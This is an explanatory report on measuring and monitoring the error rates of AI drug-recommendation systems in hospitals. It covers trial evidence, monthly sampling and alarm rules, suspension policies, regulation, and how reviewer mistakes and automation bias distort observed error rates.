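*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

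A patient can fail to recover after a good prescription, so treatment failure rates don't measure medication errors. Treatment failure is also rare, which makes it hard to study. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients, but showing that error rates of 3% and 5% differ takes about 2,360 orders in total. The smaller sample is a practical reason for hospitals to set targets for errors, even though patients care about outcomes.

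Among patients in the trial who needed antibiotics, 14 of 48 prescriptions (29%) were poor or unsafe without AI, compared with 5 of 29 (17%) with AI. These numbers are too small to show a real difference in prescribing errors.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They considered 42 of the tool's responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 of those clearly so. Because the sample contained only alerts, this 4.2% rate doesn't measure how often the tool failed to raise one, even though it looks better than most prescribing baselines. The earlier Penda study gives some idea of those failures, as its raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green.

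Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, although they had rated 918 of the responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians given correct advice of this kind could therefore go wrong far more often than the 1% of the time assumed in the earlier example of errors reaching patients.

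### Missing information and the wording of requests

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds. Most tests give the model all the facts it needs, but here the models had to request test results and other items one at a time before committing to a diagnosis and treatment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%, and the average treatment score was 58.8%.

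Models that obtained more of the available information did better. But in the last round, the models obtained only 26% of it, down from 57% in the first two, and often missed genetic results that should have guided treatment. An AI recommender that fails to request a test makes an error of omission, which can also lead it to recommend the wrong drug. The scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary wards, because the researchers chose some of the most demanding cases in the specialty.

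In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.1, at different stages of care, using the records of 405 patients with cancer of the upper throat. Scores for the quality of treatment decisions ranged from 32 to 94 out of 100, and GPT-5.1 scored highest. GPT-5.6-Luna scored highest for managing side effects, with 84.

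The researchers checked each treatment case against about 22 criteria, covering safety and use of evidence as well as the decision itself, so a score of 94 doesn't mean that 6% of the treatment decisions were wrong. A model that failed one criterion in every case would still meet about 95% of the criteria. The typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 38% of treatment cases.

All 30 models also made worse decisions when Zhang and colleagues replaced a focused question with a broad one. A detailed checklist improved the decisions, but the models then made more unsupported claims and broke more safety requirements. A hospital should therefore test a recommender with the instructions and kinds of request that staff will use, because an error rate measured with a carefully written prompt may not apply to hurried questions.

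### What a hospital can compare

The table lists each result with its date and the human performance it could fairly be compared with.

| Source | Models and date | Unit | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normand and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, late 2025 | Patient's medication review | 53% not fully right | Pharmacists' reviews of the same patients, not measured |
| *First, do NOHARM* | 24 systems, 2026 | Consultation | 2.9% to 24.6% with a potentially severe error | Generalist doctors on the same cases, compared by score |
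| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | GPT-4o, March and April 2025 | Clinic visit | Treatment errors in about 49% with AI | About 57% without AI |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o, April to July 2025 | Red alert | 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate | Warnings from human checkers, not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | 18 models from November 2024 to May 2025 | Exam question | Best models level with or ahead of pharmacists on some tasks | 27 pharmacists on a 100-question version |
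| *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* | Five language-model systems | Prescribing error in a written case | 39% missed by pharmacists with AI | Pharmacists alone on the same cases |
| Braitsch and colleagues | 32 models, July 2026 | Staged cancer case | Average treatment score of 58.8% | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 models, October 2026 | Treatment decision | Scores from 32 to 94 out of 100 | Not measured |

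None of these results can be compared directly with a baseline error rate of 7.5% of orders. Several of the studies compare AI with people, but each uses its own cases and rules. These comparisons can show whether AI helps with a task, but not whether a recommender meets a hospital's target.

Potential harm is also much more common than actual harm, as the 1995 Boston study showed, so a hospital can't compare NOHARM's rates with its count of adverse drug events. It would need experts to grade the potential harm of its doctors' errors on the same scale.

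The results also become outdated quickly. Newer models tended to score higher in Braitsch and colleagues' tests, and OpenAI already had a better model than the one used in the Penda studies when the first of those studies appeared. A hospital choosing a recommender now would probably see fewer errors than the older figures suggest, but it needs results for the version it will use.

Small changes to the existing study designs would make the results much more useful. The NHS researchers could select patients at random and ask pharmacists to review the same records without seeing the AI's output. Other experts could then judge both sets of reviews without knowing which came from the AI. Records of past medication reviews can't provide the human comparison, because in those that Normand and colleagues examined, patients' drugs changed within three months about as often after reviews that had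 recorded a problem (30.8%) as after those that hadn't (30.2%). NOHARM's study of doctors would need to sample consultations at random and report error rates for drug decisions separately.

Those studies would measure only the advice. To measure what clinicians do with it, a hospital could copy Penda's method of giving the AI to a random half of its prescribers, then have blinded experts judge a sample of drug orders from both halves. If the hospital randomized patients instead, prescribers could apply what they learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group. But orders by the same prescriber tend to be similar, so a hospital with few prescribers can learn less from the comparison.

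If each group has 52 prescribers and the correlation between errors by the same prescriber is 0.02, each prescriber would need to contribute about 41 orders to match the information in 1,180 independent orders per group. If the correlation were 0.05, no number of orders would be enough, because 52 prescribers could never provide more information than 52/0.05 = 1,040 independent orders. The hospital would then have to recruit more prescribers, perhaps by running the trial jointly with other hospitals.

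## Sampling recommendations for expert review after launch

A launch review measures the recommender's error rate with the patients, drugs and software the hospital has at the time, and all of these can change. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a method for deciding when clinicians must check an AI agent's answers. It concludes that certification before launch can't replace monitoring afterwards, and it advises hospitals not to copy each other's thresholds.

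### Why a passed test expires

Conditions can change after launch even if the software doesn't. The hospital may start treating sicker patients, or its pharmacy may drop a drug from the formulary, the list of drugs the hospital uses. A new guideline can change the correct dose, and a new laboratory system may report kidney function in different units. The supplier can also update the model. Clinicians who have seen months of good advice may give the recommender harder cases or stop reading its orders closely.

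Suppose a recommender gets 1% of routine cases and 11% of complex cases wrong. If one case in ten is complex, its overall error rate is 2%. If clinicians come to trust it and use it for complex cases more often, until three cases in ten are complex, the rate rises to 4%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, started producing more alerts. The extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study from the US Veterans Health Administration, gives this as an example of harm from performance drift, a decline in accuracy over time.

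Drift can also be slow. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* tracked several models on British heart surgery patients and found strong evidence that all of them got worse. EuroSCORE II, an established risk score, performed worst at the start and declined fastest.

Other systems have continued to perform well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals, year by year, and found little change. At one hospital, the share of patients with kidney injury rose from 14.6% to 17.6% between 2018 and 2021, but the model remained about as good at ranking patients by risk. That measure doesn't depend on how common a condition is, so it can stay the same while the share of alarms that are false changes.

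These systems predict risks and don't choose drugs, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how quickly a recommender's performance will decline and has to keep measuring it.

Software can do some of the monitoring with little effort by checking whether the incoming data or the mix of recommendations has changed. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that such indirect checks may miss changes that matter to patients. For example, when a guideline changes, many recommendations can become wrong even though the data and the recommendations look the same.

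### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals often miss even the errors that injure people. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general asked hospitals whether they had recorded cases of harm that an earlier investigation had identified. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' incident reports and other surveillance systems, and another 16% were unclear. Staff hadn't considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. HHS OIG's older *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events.

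Staff are even less likely to report a wrong dose that does no visible harm. Patient complaints won't reveal these errors either, because a patient who gets too little of a clot-preventing drug but never develops a clot has no reason to complain.

Reviewing only the recommendations that clinicians reject can mislead a hospital about how often the recommender is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians reject half of those, so the hospital sees 100 errors. If clinicians become less careful and reject only 50, the hospital sees half as many errors. It may think that the recommender has improved, even though the number of errors clinicians miss has risen from 100 to 150.

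The sample has to come from the full log of recommendations, including those that a clinician accepted and nobody questioned. A clinician's approval doesn't count as a review. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, questioned how much protection a clinician provides by looking at an X-ray that AI has interpreted. If the clinician only glances at the image, the hospital doesn't learn how often such checks catch serious mistakes.

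### A monthly sample of 200

Suppose an AI recommender makes 10,000 recommendations a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Each month a computer picks 200 at random, and experts judge them using the same rules as the baseline audit. The hospital raises an alarm if the experts find 8 or more errors.

At an error rate of 2%, the experts should find about 4 errors a month, and chance alone will produce 8 or more, enough to set off the alarm, in about 5% of months. If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm goes off in about 55% of months, so the chance of catching the rise is about 80% within two months and 91% within three. Until the rise is caught, the recommender makes about 200 extra errors a month.

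Expert time is the main constraint on review. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the time needed to check an imaging AI's past results by hand "prohibitive" and says that radiologists often resist requests to verify results as they work. Sampling makes review manageable. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 200 cases takes about 33 hours a month, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. Reviewing 50 cases a week, rather than 200 at the end of the month, takes no more time and can reveal a sudden problem sooner.

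A sample of this size is poor at finding serious errors. If they occur once in 1,000 recommendations, the chance that at least one appears among 200 is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Over a year, the chance rises to 91%, but by then the recommender will have made about 120 serious errors.

### Heavier sampling of high-risk drugs

The hospital can find serious errors sooner by sampling more heavily where they are most likely. In the EQUIP study, the odds that an error was serious were many times higher for heart and hormone-related drugs than for gut drugs. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations involve high-risk drugs such as heparin and insulin, and these account for eight of the ten serious errors expected each month. If the experts spend 150 of their 200 reviews on this group, their chance of finding at least one serious error rises from 18% to about 70%.

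Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The hospital can no longer get the overall error rate by simply adding up the errors. Suppose the experts find 6 errors in the 150 high-risk cases and 1 in the 50 others. That is 7 in 200, or 3.5%, but high-risk drugs make up three-quarters of the sample and only a tenth of the recommendations. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its share of the recommendations:

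0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%.

In other words, the recommender probably made about 40 errors in the high-risk group and 180 in the rest, or 220 in total.

The 8-error alarm doesn't work for this sample either. With error rates of 4% and 2% in the two groups, the experts would find an average of 7 errors a month, so the alarm would go off in about 40% of months even if neither rate had changed.

The 2.2% estimate is also very uncertain because it depends heavily on the 50 cases that represent 9,000 recommendations. One more error among those 50 cases would raise the estimate to 4.0%. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a simple random sample of 200.

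If the experts have enough time, a better plan is to keep the random 200 cases and add 150 high-risk ones. The 8-error alarm still works on the random sample, and the standard error of the combined estimate falls to just under 1 point. Reviewing all 350 cases at ten minutes each takes about 58 hours a month.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic, and argues for formal statistical tests. It cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. Factories have long used control charts and cumulative-sum charts for this kind of monitoring, and both need only the monthly error count.

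A control chart plots each month's error rate around a centre line at the expected rate, here 2%. The usual limits lie three standard errors from the line. With 200 cases, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points, so the upper limit is just under 5%. The hospital therefore raises an alarm at 10 or more errors.

An alarm set at 8 errors in a month rarely gives a false alarm but is slow to detect a modest rise, since it treats every month separately. A cumulative-sum chart carries evidence forward from month to month. Its score starts at zero, and each month the hospital adds the number of errors minus 6, resetting the score to zero if it falls below zero. Six is halfway between the 4 errors expected at a rate of 2% and the 8 expected at 4%. Three months in a row with 7 errors would not trigger the 8-error alarm, but they would raise the score from zero to 3.

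The table compares the rules using binomial probabilities, with the cumulative score starting from zero.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms, at 2% | Average time to alarm, at 3% | Average time to alarm, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in a month | 20 months | 3.9 months | 1.8 months |
| Cumulative score of 3 | 40 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Control chart, 10 or more errors | 11 years | 12.4 months | 3.6 months |
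| Cumulative score of 5 | 16 years | 9.5 months | 3.1 months |

A cumulative score of 5 beats the control chart in every column. A score of 3 gives half as many false alarms as the 8-error rule and takes only slightly longer to detect a doubling. The best rule depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

Very good results can be suspicious too. A recommender with a 2% error rate has less than a 2% chance of making no errors in 200 cases. If the experts find no errors several months in a row, the software may have improved, or the experts may have stopped reading carefully.

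### Rules for pausing the system

The hospital should decide before launch how it will respond to each result, because staff will be reluctant to switch off the recommender once they rely on it. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| What the experts find | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in the random 200 | Experts review 400 more recent recommendations within a week |
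| 12 or more errors in those 400 | Suspend the recommender |
| One serious error | Suspend that kind of recommendation, such as heparin doses, until somebody finds the cause |
| Two serious errors in the random samples within three months | Suspend the recommender |
| A change of model that the supplier didn't announce | Suspend the recommender until experts have tested the new version |

The extra 400 reviews keep most false alarms from suspending the recommender. If the true error rate is still 2%, the experts have an 11% chance of finding 12 or more errors, so the first two rules would wrongly suspend the recommender about once in 15 years. If the rate has doubled to 4%, they have an 88% chance, and suspension follows after about two months on average. While the recommender is working normally, the second stage adds only about 20 reviews a month on average.

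The rules for serious errors are less precise. Even if only one recommendation in 1,000 contains a serious error, the random samples will include one about twice a year, so suspending the whole system each time would be excessive. At that rate, the chance that the samples include two or more within three months is about 12%. At a rate of 5 in 1,000, the chance is about 80%.

If the hospital suspends the recommender, doctors have to write the orders themselves, and their error rate may be higher than the recommender's 4%. Suspension can still be the right decision while nobody knows why the recommender's error rate has doubled, because the new errors may be more serious or may all affect one group of patients. If the experts trace the problem to one ward or one drug, the hospital can suspend the recommender only for that ward or drug.

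*AEGIS*, a system for governing medical AI after launch, uses similar fixed thresholds. In a test with sepsis data, it rejected any new version of a model that caught less than 65% of sepsis cases. It required a clinical review if the new version caught less than 66%, or correctly cleared less than 60% of patients without sepsis. A gap of one percentage point between review and rejection gives little warning, so a hospital using this approach would probably want a wider one.

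Somebody also needs the authority to stop the software and to restart it. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the software immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again. A nurse who sees a dangerous dose at night must be able to override the software without waiting for a committee. The decision to restart can wait until experts have reviewed a fresh sample, and the supplier shouldn't make it alone.

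### After an update

An update can change the error rate immediately, and monthly sampling might take two or three months to detect the change, so the hospital should repeat the launch review for each new version. If the target is 5% and the new version's true rate is 2%, the review requires about 250 orders, fewer than the recommender handles in a day. The experts can review orders from a silent run before anybody uses the new version on patients.

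*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a similar check on a commercial sepsis model. The researchers collected data at each site immediately after the new version went live, so that health systems would know what performance to expect. A supplier's average across many hospitals can't show how well the update works with one hospital's records and patients.

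To check efficiently whether an update raised or lowered the error rate, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent cases and ask experts to judge only those where the recommendations differ. Identical recommendations are either both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between the two error rates. Suppose the versions disagree in 60 cases, and the experts find that only the new one is wrong in 25 and only the old one in 15. The update has then raised the error rate in this sample by (25 − 15)/1,000, or one percentage point. The hospital can't learn the new version's actual error rate from these 60 reviews, so it still needs the 250 reviews.

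All this depends on knowing that an update has happened. Many recommenders use a general-purpose model from another company, and that company may change the model without the supplier's involvement. The contract should require notice of any change, and the log should record which model version produced each recommendation.

### How far review can fall

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring AI with how US hospitals evaluate clinicians. A newly appointed doctor gets focused review at first, then lighter routine checks. A hospital can do the same with a recommender, for example by halving the review sample after a year without an alarm.

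Problems take longer to detect with smaller samples. With 100 cases a month and an alarm at 5 errors, the false-alarm rate stays at about 5%, but the monthly chance of catching a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% drops to 37%, from 55%. With 50 cases and an alarm at 4 errors, that chance is only 14%, so detection takes about seven months on average.

The sample should go back to 200 after an alarm, a model update, a major formulary change or the addition of a ward. It should never fall to zero, because the hospital would then have to rely on incident reports, and good results from last year don't show whether the AI's advice is correct under a guideline that changed last week. A small sample also keeps trained reviewers and working procedures in place for when the hospital needs a larger one.

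### What regulators and accreditors require

As of early December 2026, the main US, EU and UK initiatives on AI monitoring leave hospitals to choose their own sample sizes and alarm rules. Many of the documents are drafts or voluntary, and some legal duties don't apply yet.

In the United States, decision-support software that doesn't count as a medical device doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after launch, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA will also use its discretion not to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A drug recommender that advises a doctor could therefore have no FDA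 monitoring requirement.

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for software that does count as a device. The draft says manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. It also recommends that experts who label data do so without seeing each other's decisions, which would be sensible for monthly reviews too. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

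The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on some future changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can then make those changes to an approved device without a further submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. A hospital shouldn't assume the FDA has separately reviewed every update.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the agency's ideas for monitoring, including periodic clinician review of sampled outputs, repeated benchmark tests and checks for drift. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving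 Target*, points out that a design change triggers new verification under current US quality rules, but generative AI may drift without a design change. The FDA paper comes close to recommending the kind of review described here, but the agency states on the web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

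The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and it requires organizations that use the systems to monitor their operation and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk. However, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duties of organizations that use the systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date probably applies to most drug recommenders that count as medical devices, but EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

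In the UK, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out recommendations for a new framework in September. *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan* (Mills, 2026) reports that they include provisional approval, similar to a learner driver's licence, and mandatory continuous monitoring for drift. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, but hospitals and suppliers have no new legal duties until the government puts them into effect.

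The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in 2026. Coronis Health's *New Joint Commission AI Certification* describes it as voluntary and lists safety and performance monitoring under one of its five areas. The certification assesses a hospital's procedures and doesn't certify individual AI products, so it can't show whether a particular recommender still meets its error-rate target.

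## What expert, non-expert and automated reviewers can judge

The alarm rules for monthly review assume that the experts never make mistakes, but qualified clinicians often disagree about whether a treatment was wrong. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits to Penda's clinics. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.260 for history-taking, 0.285 for investigations, 0.232 for diagnosis and 0.223 for treatment.

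Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa equals 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts. The physicians who rated the Penda visits found treatment errors in roughly 53% of them, averaging the rates with and without AI. Two people who marked errors at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so a kappa of 0.223 means that the physicians agreed on about 61% of visits. Two reviewers would agree that often if each was right 74% of the time and their mistakes were independent.

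To make the ratings consistent, the researchers gave the 108 physicians example visits for every point on the five-point scale, trained them by video call and held regular sessions for questions. For treatment, the two ratings still differed by at least two points in about a third of cases, so the disagreements weren't all about borderline cases. But the physicians were rating whole visits, which leave a lot of room for opinion. Reviewers checking a drug order against a written dose tolerance should agree more often, though the hospital needs to measure whether they do.

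A low kappa is harder to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and pass 97% of sound recommendations, and 2% of recommendations are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 94% of cases, but their kappa is only 0.27. The hospital should also report the percentage of cases on which reviewers agree. Rare errors don't explain Penda's low figures, since its raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits.

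### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Blinding matters in monthly review as well as in the baseline audit. The Penda raters didn't know that their study involved an AI tool. Penda's quality team had audited 100 outputs from a previous version of the tool and rated none unsafe, but this result is less convincing because the auditors knew they were judging an AI tool that their employer was introducing.

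Reviewers should also decide what they would have done before they see the recommender's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how wrong advice affects doctors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

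If that whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 29 percentage points. Part of the fall may have occurred because the other group had correct answers to copy, and the trial had no group without AI. Still, all the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

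Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

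Similar mistakes affect drug treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. It also cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors.

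Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't help much if they can then change their minds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer. Most had been persuaded by the sources. Physicians who thought a source supported the wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

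The hospital should lock in the reviewer's own decision before revealing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer then says whether the recommendation was acceptable, because a different choice isn't always an error. In 200 cases, for example, a reviewer might make the same choice as the AI in 170, make a different choice but consider both equally acceptable in 26, and judge the AI's choice wrong in 4. The agreement rate is then 85% and the error rate 2%. The reviewer could still be too quick to accept the AI's choice after seeing it, so a colleague should judge the 30 cases where the decisions differ, without knowing which decision came from the AI.

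Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians provide better care when they see AI advice early or late. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately if the advice came after their own first judgement, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, because they rarely changed a diagnosis they had already made. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which both orders improved diagnosis. But a reviewer is meant to check the AI independently, so the radiologists' reluctance to revise would be an advantage.

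### How reviewers' mistakes change the error rate

Let p be the recommender's true error rate. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and Sp (specificity) the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer passes. The error rate the hospital observes is then

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

If the true error rate is 2% and a reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, then out of 10,000 recommendations the reviewer catches 160 of the 200 errors but also objects to 294 of the 9,800 sound ones. The observed error rate is 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, and only about a third of the objections are justified.

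These values are realistic for at least one pharmacy task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check photographs of filled pill bottles against a reference picture. Without AI help, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills and accepted 94.6% of the right ones. If 2% of the bottles were wrong, reviewers this accurate would report an error rate of 6.9%.

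Mistakes like these can make the earlier rules give wrong results. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would trigger the alarm, set at 8 errors in 200, in about 69% of months instead of 5%, even if the true error rate stayed at 2%. A recommender with a true error rate of 3% would appear to have a rate of 5.3% and would probably fail the launch test for a 5% target.

Reviewer mistakes distort comparisons less than they distort individual error rates. If the same reviewer judges doctors with a true error rate of 6%, the observed rate is 7.6%. The recommender still has a lower observed rate, but the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.3. This is a good reason to have the same people judge both, as in the baseline audit. It works only if they are equally good at spotting the doctors' errors and the recommender's, so they shouldn't see the recommender's written explanation.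 *AI Consilium* cites research in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

If the hospital knows Se and Sp, it can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the example, this gives (4.54% − 3%) / 77% = 2%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen correction.

When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the reviewer's specificity. If specificity is 96%, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 0.7%, and if it is 98%, the true rate is 3.3%. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one point either way, the hospital would need the reviewer to judge about 1,100 recommendations already known to be sound. Sensitivity matters less, since a value of 70% or 90% would change the estimated true rate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

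The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 200 reviewed cases, the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a perfect reviewer. Matching the perfect reviewer's precision would take nearly four times as many cases. About one month in ten, the formula would give a negative error rate.

Reducing reviewers' mistakes is usually better than correcting for them. In the baseline audit, two experts judge each case independently and a third adjudicates any disagreement. If each expert has Se = 80% and Sp = 97% and their mistakes are independent, the panel catches 90% of errors and wrongly objects to only 0.3% of sound recommendations. At a true error rate of 2%, the panel would then observe a rate of 2.05%. The third expert is needed for only about 13 cases in 200, but the second doubles the reading time.

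The hospital could save time by having a second reviewer check only the cases that the first rejects. This removes most of the false objections but doesn't catch errors that the first reviewer missed. Even full adjudication, in which two reviewers check every case and a third expert settles disagreements, misses an error that both reviewers overlook.

Now consider a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors and objects to just 0.5% of sound recommendations. If the recommender is wrong 8% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors in PROTECT, the observed rate is

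0.08 × 20% + 0.92 × 0.5% ≈ 2.1%.

The recommender would almost certainly pass the launch test for a 5% target. It would also look better than the recommender with a true error rate of 2% did under the more careful reviewer. Two reviewers this lenient would agree in about 97% of cases, more often than the careful pair, so high agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate.

### What non-experts can check

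Hospitals may be tempted to give some of the review to administrators or data labellers, who cost less than pharmacists and doctors. The table shows what a trained non-expert could check about a heparin order.

| Question | Can a non-expert answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the order carry the right patient's name and number? | Yes, by comparing it with the record |
| Are the drug, dose, units and route all present and legible? | Yes |
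| Is the dose below the hospital's written maximum? | Yes, if the rule leaves nothing to interpret |
| Does the cited guideline contain the dose that the recommender attributes to it? | Usually |
| Is it the right guideline for this patient? | No |
| Does the dose suit the patient's kidneys, bleeding risk and other drugs? | No |
| Did the patient need a test or another drug that the recommender left out? | No, unless a written checklist covers it |

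Most serious mistakes fall under the last three questions. A non-expert who caught every clerical error in PROTECT and nothing else would have a sensitivity of 26%, close to the lenient reviewer's. The same non-expert would have a sensitivity near zero when checking a recommender that can't make clerical errors.

Non-experts can usefully check sources, but an accurate citation doesn't guarantee good advice. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues judged that only 61% of the individual sources supported the AI's answer. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. A missing or irrelevant source is therefore a good reason to send a case to an expert, but approving every answer with a supporting source would still let through the 7% of those answers that were wrong.

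Lay people are poor judges of the advice itself. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 non-experts to rate answers to medical questions (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025). Some answers were written by a doctor on an online platform and others by a language model. Physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctor's, and rated even the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid as the doctor's.

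If a reviewer objects to 10% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones, the observed error rate will be 10% whatever the true rate is. No formula can recover the true rate from such ratings. The correction would require dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero here.

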